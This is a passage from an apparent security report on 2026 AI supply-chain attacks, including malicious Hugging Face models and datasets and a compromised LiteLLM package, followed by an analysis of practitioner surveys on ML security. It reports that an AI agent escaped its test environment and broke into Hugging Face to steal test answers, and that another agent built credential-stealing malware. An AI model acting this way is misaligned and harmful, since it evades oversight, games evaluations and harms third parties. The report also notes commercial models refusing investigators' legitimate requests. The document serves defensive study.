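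Hugging Face had some warning that datasets could carry hostile code. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* cites an earlier study that found nine malicious loading scripts among more than 176,000 datasets. In July 2025, Hugging Face removed support for loading scripts from its public datasets library, but its own servers could still run code from a dataset a year later.

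Hugging Face could have prevented the break-in by closing those paths, which it has now done. Keeping valuable credentials off a server that opens strangers' files would have limited the damage. OpenAI could have prevented the attack by using a test environment that its models couldn't escape. Hugging Face's users could do little except replace their access tokens afterward, as the company advised.

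During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the agent's commands with commercial language models, but they refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

### Models published by an AI agent

On November 24, 2026, an AI agent published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog investigated and concluded with high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, an offensive hacking tool running on GPT-5.4. The person directing it is unknown.

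The fake model had three ways to run the attacker's code. The configuration file pointed to Python scripts that would run if the user set trust_remote_code=True. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template was written to escape its sandbox. Any of these would collect the passwords and keys in a server's settings, along with details of its hardware and connections.

The program then uploaded the data it had collected to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. This was a clever choice because a company that uses the hub's models has to allow traffic to it. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an earlier campaign that stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets.

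Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The program stole the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list and posted them to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them. The task list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

Five hours later, the same account uploaded mistral-7b-utterance, which contained only the configuration and scripts, with no weights. A scanner for dangerous pickles had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign that the program had run on a real victim's server.

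The usual defaults would have blocked the first model: trust_remote_code off, weights_only=True in PyTorch 2.6 or later, and the restricted template environment in Transformers. A team that turned on trust_remote_code to get an unfamiliar model working would have had no protection against the second. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting servers download from the hub but not upload to it, which would stop a thief's program from sending its results there.

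### An exposed notebook server

Attackers can also target the machines practitioners work on. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that on May 10, 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker exploit a known flaw in an internet-exposed server running Marimo, a notebook program that lets data scientists write and run Python code in a web browser. The attacker took two cloud credentials from the machine, used them to get an SSH key from the victim's cloud secrets store, and copied a database, all in under an hour. Sysdig believes that an AI agent carried out everything after the initial break-in.

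The Marimo server was left exposed, like the ComfyUI servers, but in this case an attacker got in. Updating Marimo or putting it behind a firewall would have kept the attacker out. If the notebook's credentials had given access only to the data it needed, the attacker might not have got beyond the notebook. The evidence is weaker than for the other incidents because it comes from one company's observation, and we can't tell from a single attack how often exposed notebook servers lose data.

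### How the attackers got in

| Incident | Impersonation | Stolen credentials | What ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A lookalike web address received the data | Used to publish the packages | Installing or starting Python software |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Copied OpenAI's model page | Not needed to get in | A script that the victim started |
| Hugging Face intrusion | None reported | Used to spread after entry | Automatic processing of a dataset |
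| AI agent's models | Names resembling Llama and Mistral | Not needed to get in | Loading a model |
| Marimo server | None reported | Used to spread after entry | A flaw in an exposed server |

All five attacks put code on victims' machines and tried to steal credentials. The credentials matter more than the first machine because an attacker can use them to access a company's databases and stored models or to publish under a trusted name.

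The victims' actions varied much more. Victims of the fake Privacy Filter had to run an unfamiliar file, which a careful engineer might not have done. Those who installed LiteLLM were installing a genuine package from its usual source, as practitioners do every day. Advice to download only from reputable publishers would have helped only the first group.

### Poisoned data and backdoored weights

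None of the five accounts describes an attacker poisoning training data or planting a backdoor in a model's weights. The dataset in the Hugging Face intrusion was dangerous to the computer that opened it, not to a model trained on it. An intruder with enough access to the hub could have replaced a popular model's weights, so the absence of evidence of tampering is important. This agent apparently wanted only the test answers.

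News reports can be misread because "backdoor" can mean either a program that gives an attacker control of a computer or hidden behavior in a model's answers. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) uses the first meaning to describe about 100 models that JFrog had flagged on the hub. The malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 also carried their attacks outside the weights.

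Microsoft's Twitter chatbot is a real and well-documented case of hostile training data, since its harmful tweets were public. It shows that a system is easy to corrupt if it trains on strangers' messages without checks. Because the users who corrupted it acted openly, the case provides no evidence about secret triggers. Carlini and colleagues searched for poisoned image domains and found no attack. The evidence that real attackers use concealed poisoning or backdoored weights is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they use malicious code.

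### Whether real attackers use simple means

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) drew attention to this gap in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Many evasion attacks in research papers depend on gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change a model's output. The paper argues that people who attack real machine-learning systems use simpler tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritized defenses against adversarial machine learning. It calls for threat models that account for the cost of an attack.

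If attackers choose the easiest method that gets them what they want, a team with little time should block the easy methods first, because defending against a harder attack achieves little while an easier one still works. On this view, a practitioner who neglects poisoning may have made a sensible decision rather than overlooked the threat.

Poisoning and extraction may go unreported because they are hard to notice. A stolen password can lead to a strange login or an unexpected bill, but a model with a backdoor passes its tests, and an attacker who copies a model through queries looks like a busy customer. If victims noticed only 1 percent of poisoning attacks, the probability that nobody noticed any of 100 attacks would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A lack of reports would then be weak evidence that the attacks were not happening.

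This reply weakens the evidence for the first argument but provides none of its own. One could defend almost any fear by saying the attacks are invisible. It is more useful to ask what the attackers in the known cases wanted, and whether attacking a model's behavior would have been a good way to get it.

Most of the attackers wanted passwords and keys, which malicious code can steal at once. Even an attacker who wanted a model would often do better to steal cloud credentials, which may allow copying the weights directly, than to imitate the model through thousands of queries. Similarly, the agent that broke into Hugging Face targeted the stored solutions to a test in order to do well on it.

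That intrusion involved a previously unknown flaw, an escape from a test environment and thousands of steps across several clusters, so "simple" does not quite describe it. Like the other attacks, though, it used weaknesses in ordinary software. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not.

Poisoning requires patience and a lot of trial and error, which is a burden for a person but might be less of one for an agent that can take 17,600 actions in a few days. None of these incidents shows an agent carrying out poisoning, so this possibility is a reason to revisit the priorities from time to time, but not to reverse them now.

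The argument is also weaker for some products. The fraudster who rewords messages to get past the retailer's model doesn't need gradients, and the attack takes little effort and makes money directly. A team that runs a fraud filter or a loan-approval model should therefore expect attacks on its predictions, even if they are simple. But if the same team installs unpinned packages and runs scripts from strangers, the incidents of 2026 suggest that it should fix those problems before searching for hidden triggers.

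### Who detects and publishes attacks

People discovered several of these attacks partly because the attackers made mistakes. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug in the LiteLLM malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed victims' machines. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, might have taken much longer to notice a competent version. The ARTEX agent was discovered because it stole from its own machine. Better attackers are presumably missing from the record more often than careless ones, which may partly explain why real attackers appear to use simple means.

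Ordinary malware is also hard to detect, but it is easier to trace than poisoning once someone finds it. LiteLLM could publish the names of the malicious file and web addresses, and any company could search its machines for them. LiteLLM could also compare its earlier releases with the source code, and it confirmed that versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 were clean. A team that suspects poisoning usually has no such names to search for and no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

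Attackers can also interfere with reports of their attacks. FutureSearch says that the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion of the LiteLLM malware as "not planned", and that hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the account.

Much of the published work comes from companies such as HiddenLayer and JFrog, which sell security products and search public hubs. They scan files, so they are likely to find malicious ones. Elastic Security Labs' account of the Hugging Face intrusion matches each stage to the company's own detection rules. Hugging Face's decisions to remove the repositories support the findings, but the companies' products and methods affect which attacks get attention. Nobody outside the retailer could scan its private training data or notice that someone had copied its model.

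Novelty probably also affects which attacks get reported, since an attack by an AI agent is more newsworthy than a stolen password. AI agents feature in three of the five incidents, and a bot was involved in the theft from Trivy that led to a fourth, but these counts don't show what share of all attacks use AI.

Early reports also change. Hugging Face published its first disclosure before anyone had identified OpenAI's models as the attacker and before it had finished checking whether customers were affected. High initial counts also tend to fall after closer inspection. JFrog flagged roughly 100 models in 2024, but most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, and it described only 10 as "truly malicious". Practitioners may overestimate the harm if they read only the first headline, or wrongly conclude that there were no attacks if they hear of none.

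## Surveys of what practitioners know about attacks

A security engineer would have recognized most of the techniques in the incidents of 2026, but few practitioners are security engineers. Researchers have used questionnaires to ask practitioners which attacks they have heard of, which ones worry them and how much access they give outsiders. Four of these questionnaires drew between 12 and 271 responses each. All the responses predate the 2026 incidents, so they can't show what practitioners have learned since.

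### Familiarity with attacks and defenses

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 83 practitioners between July and October 2020. In an earlier pilot study, 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students described in their own words the threats and defenses they knew. The researchers used these answers to draw up a list of four attacks and 14 defenses for the main survey.

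The attacks were poisoning, evasion, inversion and impersonation. In inversion, an attacker queries a model to learn about its training data. In impersonation, an attacker imitates a person's data records, for example to get into a system. Respondents read each attack's name and a short explanation, then said whether they were unfamiliar with it, were familiar with it, or had already implemented a defense against it.

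Twenty-four percent of respondents had not heard of any of the four attacks. More than half had heard of each attack, and none was significantly better known than the others. Only 10 to 20 percent had implemented a defense against any given attack.

Familiarity with defenses varied much more. Up to half of the respondents had implemented ordinary measures, such as restricting access to a model, running it on secure servers, removing suspicious training data or tracking the data's provenance. Far fewer had used defenses specific to machine learning, such as adversarial training, which trains a model on deceptive inputs with the correct labels. Most did not know the methods for protecting privacy or ownership, such as differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person.

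Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as implementing a defense. A retailer's team, for example, might say it tracks provenance because it keeps a list of the web pages it scraped, even though that list would not reveal a poisoned comment on one of the pages.

Most respondents had learned about security through practice (73.5 percent) or self-study (67.5 percent), and only 30 percent at university. The paper's title comes from a comment by someone who worked mainly on research systems, where an attack might do little harm.

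Boenisch and colleagues also asked who took care of the models' security. Respondents could name themselves, a group, a designated expert or nobody. Usually somebody did the job, but some respondents at both small and large companies said nobody did. Some added that it fell to the IT department or to whoever deployed the model. One relied on Google's and Amazon's cloud services to train models and store data, and hoped their default protection was enough.

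### What the awareness score measures

Boenisch and colleagues concluded that awareness was relatively low, based partly on a median awareness score of 0.389 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score alone is not enough to support the conclusion.

To build the score, the researchers applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a hidden quantity behind answers that tend to go together, to the answers about all 18 attacks and defenses. One such quantity accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the answers. Five defenses were only weakly related to it, so the researchers dropped them and calculated each person's score from the four attacks and the other nine defenses.

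The raw scores ran from −1.55 to 2.21. The researchers then stretched them to fit a scale from 0 to 1:

awareness = (raw score + 1.55) / 3.76

This scale gives the least aware respondent 0 and the most aware 1, however much either knows. Raw scores of this kind normally average zero, which becomes 1.55 / 3.76, or 0.41, on this scale. The median of 0.389 therefore shows only that the middle respondent was close to the group average.

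If three people answer 2, 4 and 7 questions correctly on a 100-question test, this rescaling gives them scores of 0, 0.4 and 1. It gives the same scores to three experts who answer 92, 94 and 97 correctly.

The choice of defenses also affects the score. Knowing about homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted data, raises it, but knowing about adversarial training or about monitoring the inputs to a deployed model does not, because the researchers dropped those two defenses and three others. An engineer who is good at protecting models but has never worked on privacy could therefore get a low score.

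The 24 percent who had heard of none of the attacks are better evidence of low awareness, since that figure doesn't depend on how the other respondents did. But even if the 83 people had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 34 percent.

The score is more useful for comparing respondents. Awareness rose with years of work in machine learning, with a correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who developed their own models or tools also scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. Because the score counted both knowledge and implemented defenses, the more experienced respondents and the developers may simply have had more opportunities to implement defenses.

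Academic degrees made no significant difference, but the survey had little chance of detecting one because two-thirds of the respondents had a master's degree and only 14 had a bachelor's degree or less.

Sixty-five percent of respondents called the security of their models important or very important, but those who considered it more important were hardly more aware (a correlation of 0.07). Respondents knew from the introduction that the survey was about security, which may have encouraged them to call security important even if they had given it little thought.

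### Attacks that worry practitioners

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about their concerns and experiences. They first asked about the most pressing security challenges in the practitioners' work with AI, before describing any attacks, to avoid suggesting answers.

They then sorted the answers into categories, sometimes placing one answer in several. The largest category, with 52 entries, was data, and many of these answers were as vague as "data leak". Another 35 entries were about ordinary security problems such as access control. Only 21 were about attacks specific to machine learning, including seven mentions of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model extraction.

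Next, respondents read descriptions of six unnamed threats and rated how relevant each was to their work. The researchers had made up one of the six, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. The table below shows the average ratings for all respondents, and separately for those who had and had not taken a lecture or intensive course in adversarial machine learning.

| Threat | All 139 | 40 with a course | 99 without |
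|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 2.88 | 2.17 |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 2.40 | 1.42 |
| Model extraction | 1.71 | 2.35 | 1.44 |
| Made-up threat | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Respondents chose from four levels, from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", or said that they didn't know or didn't understand the threat. The averages include replies without a rating, apparently coded as low or negative numbers, so they are useful for ranking the threats but don't correspond to points on the scale.

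Poisoning ranked highest, but it also came first in the questionnaire. The researchers could not randomize the order, and they suspect that respondents got tired.

The made-up threat ranked far below the others, so most respondents seem to have thought about what they were reading. Those who rated it highly relevant may have agreed with anything that sounded technical, or they may have had a real danger in mind. A dataset that runs code, like the one in the Hugging Face intrusion, can delete a model, although a pattern in the data cannot.

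Grosse and colleagues also asked participants why they gave their ratings. People who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders had no access to their data (14 mentions), that the attack didn't fit their use of AI (9) or that nobody would have a motive (8). One worked with data from clinical studies that the company ran itself. Those who took poisoning seriously often pointed to their own application, such as a security product that attackers would want to evade.

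The main worry about membership inference was a data breach (21 mentions). Eight people feared losing intellectual property through model extraction, while three said they replaced their models so often that a copy would have little value.

In many of these answers, practitioners did a simple form of threat modeling by considering what an attacker could reach and would gain. A practitioner who calls an attack irrelevant may therefore understand it well.

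### Attacks that practitioners have experienced

In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 respondents (17.3 percent) said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked about the most severe case, five described attacks on machine learning, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as break-ins to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine answers were empty or too vague to classify.

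Three of the five machine-learning cases involved evasion. In one, job seekers had sent spam to improve their chances with a hiring system. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that these were deliberately caused.

The other two cases involved poisoning. In the more detailed one, a partner company's employees who were labeling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The retailer's team would face the same kind of attack from a hostile contractor. The account comes from a single anonymous answer, but few other reports of real poisoning exist.

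About 2 percent of respondents described an apparently deliberate attack on a model, not counting the two vehicle cases. The true rate could be higher, because each respondent described only one incident and may have missed others. About half of respondents rated the risk of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2 percent rated it as high or very high.

### Whether training goes with concern

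The 40 people who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning rated all five real threats as significantly more relevant than the other 99 did. They did not rate the made-up threat significantly higher, so they weren't just more worried about everything. Part of the gap may come from "I don't know" answers by people who hadn't taken such a course, which apparently lowered the averages. Having taken a general machine-learning course was associated with greater concern only about evasion and membership inference.

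The courses may not have caused the concern, because people who already worry about attacks are more likely to take a course on them. Grosse and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

Respondents who had taken a course also reported more protective measures at their organizations, such as documentation and security testing, averaging 3.45 compared with 2.72 for those who had not. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the p-value of 0.0024 in the paper's main text implies. The appendix gives 0.05, and only that value fits the test statistic.

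In a survey published in February 2026, Kakkad and colleagues questioned 12 professionals recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni platform. Their tables do not support the survey's apparent finding that concern was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning.

The tables compare people's backgrounds with how relevant they considered security to machine learning, which is not quite the same as how concerned they were about attacks. Four people chose "extremely relevant", seven "moderately relevant" and one "relevant". Only one of the seven people with an education in security chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without. Any pattern in these answers would count against the paper's conclusion.

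The paper's p-values are also wrong. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as unusual as the observed one. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 answers came from people with an education in security. In 28 of these, the seven answers are one "extremely relevant" and six "moderately relevant", as in the survey. The paper reports 28 / 792, or 0.035, as the p-value, which is the probability of that outcome alone. The test also has to include every other outcome that is no more likely, which brings the total to 57 / 792, or 0.07.

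The table that appears to cover education in machine learning also gives 0.07 after this correction, instead of the reported 0.056, so the apparent difference between the two backgrounds disappears. For years of experience in security, the corrected value is about 0.80, which is no evidence of a link.

A sample of 12 people can show very little. Five of the 12 said they had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project. If the 12 had been a random sample, the true share among all such practitioners could be anywhere from 15 to 72 percent, but they were not, and many had studied at the same university.

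### The access that attackers would have

Practitioners may be right to ignore an attack that nobody could carry out against their systems. The later survey by Grosse and colleagues, which received 271 responses between April and July 2023, provides some evidence on this.

About a third of respondents (32.8 percent) let outsiders send inputs to the model and see the outputs, but kept the training data and weights private. A quarter (25.1 percent) gave outsiders no access. Only 7.7 percent said that their model's weights were publicly available.

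Attacks through queries had many more possible targets than attacks on training data. Just over 35 percent of respondents allowed the queries and answers that most model extraction attacks require, and 37.3 percent met the conditions for membership inference. Only 4.7 percent gave outsiders access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, which a backdoor attack requires.

That low figure depends on what respondents meant by access. Of those who said that outsiders could not access their training data, only 47.1 percent used no public data. About 17 percent got more than half of their training data from public sources, which outsiders may be able to alter. In the survey of 139 practitioners, a respondent's claim that nobody could access the training samples may have been true only of the copy on the company's servers.

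Grosse and colleagues found the same generous assumptions in research on poisoning as in research on backdoors. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers they considered, the attacker changed between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and in the other three the attacker changed more. At most 10.7 percent of respondents took between 10 and 30 percent of their training data from public sources. Respondents tended to use either no public data or a lot of it.

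The researchers recommend more work on attacks that change less than 10 percent of the data. The mismatch is not very reassuring, though, because even a company that takes 1 percent of its data from the web may collect far more than the 250 documents that were enough for an attack in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Researchers also neglect some fairly common situations. In 7.4 percent of cases, outsiders could send inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker would have to develop the attack on another model. In about 10 percent of cases, outsiders could see outputs but not choose the inputs, and very few papers on model extraction cover this setting.

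Experience with AI security had no detectable effect on how much access respondents gave outsiders. Some may have understood the risks but had to give access anyway, because a company that sells predictions has to let customers query its model. Respondents with more years of general AI experience did use slightly less public data, with a correlation of −0.23.

### Who answered the surveys

All of these samples probably include too many people interested in security. Of the 1,471 people who clicked the link to the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, only 94 finished it, and the researchers excluded 11 of those, who were students. Nobody was paid, so people who found the subject dull had little reason to continue.

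Grosse and colleagues found some of their 139 respondents in an online community for users of a toolbox that tests models against attacks. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined to take part because they knew too little, had never encountered the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. The survey therefore missed people who knew little about these attacks, and the share of practitioners who had never heard of them was probably higher than in the surveys.

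A larger sample does not solve this problem. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of around 6 percent for their 271 respondents, but that covers only random sampling error. They too recruited through online communities, including one devoted to the security of machine learning.

The samples are also geographically narrow. Sixty-four of the 83 people in the 2020 survey worked in Europe, and most respondents to the two larger surveys worked for organizations in Europe or North America.

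### Recognizing an attack and understanding it

In the 2020 survey, respondents only had to say that an attack was familiar. The explanation next to each name helped people who knew the attack by another name. But a sentence about an attacker adding records to the training data is easy to understand, so some respondents may have felt they had heard of the attack before even if they hadn't.

Some answers to Grosse and colleagues show that a rating can reveal little about how well people understand an attack. When people explained why evasion was not relevant to them, five wrote about their training data, for example that it was of high quality, although evasion doesn't involve the training data. Six people who did consider evasion relevant treated it as an ordinary fault, such as overfitting (when a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones). Many of these people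 would probably have said they were familiar with evasion.

Survey answers can also understate what people know. Kakkad and colleagues asked the eight participants who had worked with neural networks what an attacker might be able to do to such a network. Five chose poisoning, two chose altering an input and one chose reverse engineering the model. All three attacks are possible, so a participant who chose only poisoning may still have known about the others.

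Researchers could estimate how often people exaggerate by adding a fake attack to the list. Suppose that 60 percent of respondents claim to know poisoning and 15 percent claim to know the fake attack. If people who don't know poisoning also claim to know it 15 percent of the time, the share *k* who really know it satisfies

*k* + 0.15 (1 − *k*) = 0.60,

so *k* is about 0.53. The made-up threat in the survey of 139 practitioners came close to such a check, but the researchers asked whether it was relevant, not whether respondents had heard of it.

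A corrected figure would still measure only recognition. To test understanding, researchers could describe a case and ask what follows from it. For example, they could ask whether the retailer's model could still contain a backdoor if it labels 94 percent of test messages correctly.

Practitioners may find it even harder to judge their own defenses. Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 respondents how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale up to 100. The estimates averaged about 50 and varied so widely that the researchers didn't use them. Many respondents may not have known the answer.

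### Supply-chain threats that researchers did not ask about

The table below lists each survey by its number of respondents and shows which threats the researchers asked about. Most of the omissions involve the model supply chain.

| Threat | 83 people | 139 people | 271 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Familiarity and defenses | Relevance | Outsiders' access | Whether it is possible |
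| Altered inputs | Familiarity and defenses | Relevance | Outsiders' access | Whether it is possible |
| Backdoor | Not asked | Relevance | Outsiders' access | Not asked |
| Tampered pretrained model | Not asked | Not asked | Only whether they use such models | Not asked |
| Malicious package | Not asked | Not asked | Only whether they use open-source code | Not asked |
| Model file that runs code | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
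| Stolen publishing credentials | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

These threats could affect most of the 271 practitioners. Almost 89 percent used open-source code to develop their models, and only about a quarter said they used no pretrained models from third parties. Grosse and colleagues did not ask whether respondents checked the code or models before using them, but they suggest that other researchers find out whether practitioners compare hashes.

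As a result, someone could do badly in these surveys and still be well prepared for the attacks of 2026. An engineer who pins every package and refuses to load pickle files from strangers would count among the least aware respondents if they had never heard of the four attacks in the 2020 survey. Someone who could explain all four might still have run the script in the fake Privacy Filter repository.

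The surveys also left out threats that became important with language models, such as prompt injection and malicious chat templates. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT from their questionnaire, because they wanted practitioners who dealt directly with models or data.

When Grosse and colleagues asked an open question about security challenges, one respondent named the open-source supply chain and gave Log4J, a widely used logging package with a serious flaw, as an example. Another wrote that traditional attacks still seemed the most common ones in AI. These answers don't show how many others knew about such threats, because people asked for their most pressing problem don't list everything they know.

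## How practitioners choose and judge shared models

Digregorio and colleagues asked whether practitioners know that a model file can run code, a question that the surveys of familiarity with attacks did not cover. They reported the results in the same paper that described the flaws in Keras and Skops. They recruited through social media and direct contact with people in universities and companies, and did not reveal that the survey was about security. Sixty-two people answered, and 53 had loaded or shared models. Thirty-three of those 53 named machine learning or AI as their main field, nine named cybersecurity, and the other 11 came from related fields such as robotics.

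### Comfort with loading options

Respondents looked at four short Python scripts that loaded a shared model. Two used Keras, one with safe_mode off and one with it on. The other two used PyTorch, one with weights_only off and one with it on. Respondents rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort, either in their own words or from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and security risks.

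| Script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode=False | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode=True | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only=False | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

The first row is fairly encouraging. Even if all nine cybersecurity specialists were among the 44 respondents who worried, at least 35 of the 44 non-specialists worried too. Most practitioners in this sample knew that loading a model could run hostile code, or at least recognized the danger when the option's name hinted at it and the list of reasons included it.

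With safe_mode on, four of the 44 non-specialists still worried about code execution, compared with four of the nine specialists. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that labels such as "safe" create misplaced trust. Google's security team conceded to them that safe_mode was "maybe a poor name".

Some of the added comfort was justified, though, because safe_mode blocks the easiest attack, which uses Lambda layers. Its flaws left some risk, but nobody can say which comfort score would have matched that risk.

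The survey also had no neutral script for comparison. Every respondent rated both settings, and "safe_mode=False" reads like a warning, so part of the gap may come from alarm at that setting rather than false reassurance from the other. The researchers could have tested this by showing a separate group a script that didn't mention the option.

Comparing the two riskier scripts gives better evidence that names matter. Turning off weights_only is at least as dangerous as turning off safe_mode, yet 16 fewer people worried about it. The name might explain the difference, because "weights_only=False" sounds like a choice about how much of the model to load. Familiarity could also explain it, since weights_only=False was PyTorch's default for years and many respondents had probably loaded files this way without trouble.

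The two safer scripts are harder to compare. Respondents were told in the survey that with weights_only=True they would have to get the model's code separately, perhaps from someone else. Getting code this way is a real risk, so those who still worried may have been right.

The direction of these changes is fairly clear despite the small sample. At least 36 of the 53 people stopped worrying about code execution when safe_mode was on, and the p-values for the increases in comfort were about 0.000000003 for Keras and 0.005 for PyTorch. But the researchers did not draw a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

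Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans its files. That is reasonable up to a point, since scanners catch many simple attacks, but some of the researchers' own uploads had been wrongly labeled "Safe".

### An option that names the danger

The option name trust_remote_code is more accurate than safe_mode because it makes clear what users are agreeing to trust. Developers still misunderstand it. In the online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues analyzed, some thought it gave permission to load metadata, and others confused it with pinning a model to a fixed revision. Pinning protects users from later changes to the code, but not from code that was malicious from the start. Many developers also did not know which files in a repository would run, or whether those files would be isolated from the rest of the machine.

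Other developers understood the risk and refused to turn the option on. Some copied the repository and edited its files by hand, and some asked the maintainers of the official library to include the model's code. Organizers of some model leaderboards forbid the option.

People rarely post about an option that works as they expect, so these discussions can't show how common each misunderstanding is. But they suggest that renaming safe_mode would solve only part of the problem.

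### Whether developers switch to safer formats

Changing a model's file format takes more effort than saying that code execution is a worry. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined how model owners responded when Hugging Face did most of that work for them. The company offers a tool that converts a PyTorch file to safetensors and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model.

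The tool sent pull requests to 35,094 repositories. Owners accepted 13.9 percent of them and left 83.5 percent open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024.

A request may still be open because the owner abandoned the model or never noticed the request, rather than because they refused it. Casey and colleagues found only 27 requests with comments from at least two people. Commenters often worried about whether the converted file still worked, and some developers reported corrupted files or worse results. Owners also had a security reason to be careful, since HiddenLayer showed in February 2024 that an attacker could hijack the conversion tool because it loaded the old PyTorch file unsafely. One developer wrote that the main benefit of safetensors was faster loading, not protection.

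Of the older repositories that had used the tool, 394 (98.7 percent) kept the original PyTorch file next to the new one. This helps people whose software needs the old format, but it also leaves the pickle available to load. *PickleBall* (2025), which introduced the experimental loader of the same name, found that monthly downloads of pickle models on Hugging Face were still rising in March 2025. Repositories that offered only safetensors or GGUF files had few downloads by comparison. Since many repositories contain both a pickle and a safetensors file, these counts don't show which file people loaded.

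### What people look for in a model

Teams make most of the decisions that determine their risk before anyone chooses a loading option. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for an early study of these decisions, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023). The users described much the same process, in which they decided whether an existing model could do the job, searched the hub for candidates, tried a few on their own data, and deployed the one that worked best.

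Most of the 12 practitioners used popularity to choose among models, because they thought it showed that other people trusted the model. Ten complained that models' pages lacked important details, and nine complained that models did not perform as claimed. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks.

In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who use such models in applications on GitHub (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). Both groups rated how much ten kinds of information mattered when choosing a model. Producers answered too because they often build on other people's models. The table below shows the share of each group who called eight of these kinds "critical".

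| Information | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| License | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Which model it was made from | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Download or usage statistics | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Known organization | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Likes and other signs of popularity | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Popularity seems to have gone from a main criterion in 2023 to the least important one in 2026, but the two studies measured it in different ways, and a rating of "critical" is a high bar. When Ajibode and colleagues counted all the ratings, from "not important" to "critical", likes scored about 62 percent as high as documentation among consumers. Practitioners would still have good reason to trust popularity less, since attackers have inflated download counts and likes.

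People may also rely on popularity without thinking of it as a criterion. Someone on the retailer's team might sort the hub's classifiers by downloads, open the first five and choose the one with the best documentation. They could honestly say they chose it for its documentation, although they had already ruled out thousands of models by popularity. An attacker who faked enough downloads could get a malicious model onto the shortlist.

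The ten kinds of information did not include scan results, file formats or whether a model needed its own code to run. The ratings therefore can't show how many people check these before downloading.

### How much security matters in the choice

In a separate question, Ajibode and colleagues asked respondents to pick their top three concerns from a list of 11 risks of reusing a model. Security vulnerabilities in the weights or code were among the top three for 22 percent of producers and 18.9 percent of consumers. More consumers picked performance that doesn't match the claims (42.1 percent) or incomplete documentation (31.6 percent).

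A respondent who left security out of the top three may still have cared about it. Consumers picked about 2.2 risks each on average, so if their choices had been spread evenly, about 20 percent of them would have picked each risk. Security was therefore a typical concern, but far fewer consumers picked it than picked whether the model works. *From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists model usage, performance and output quality among seven kinds of difficulty developers have with reused models.

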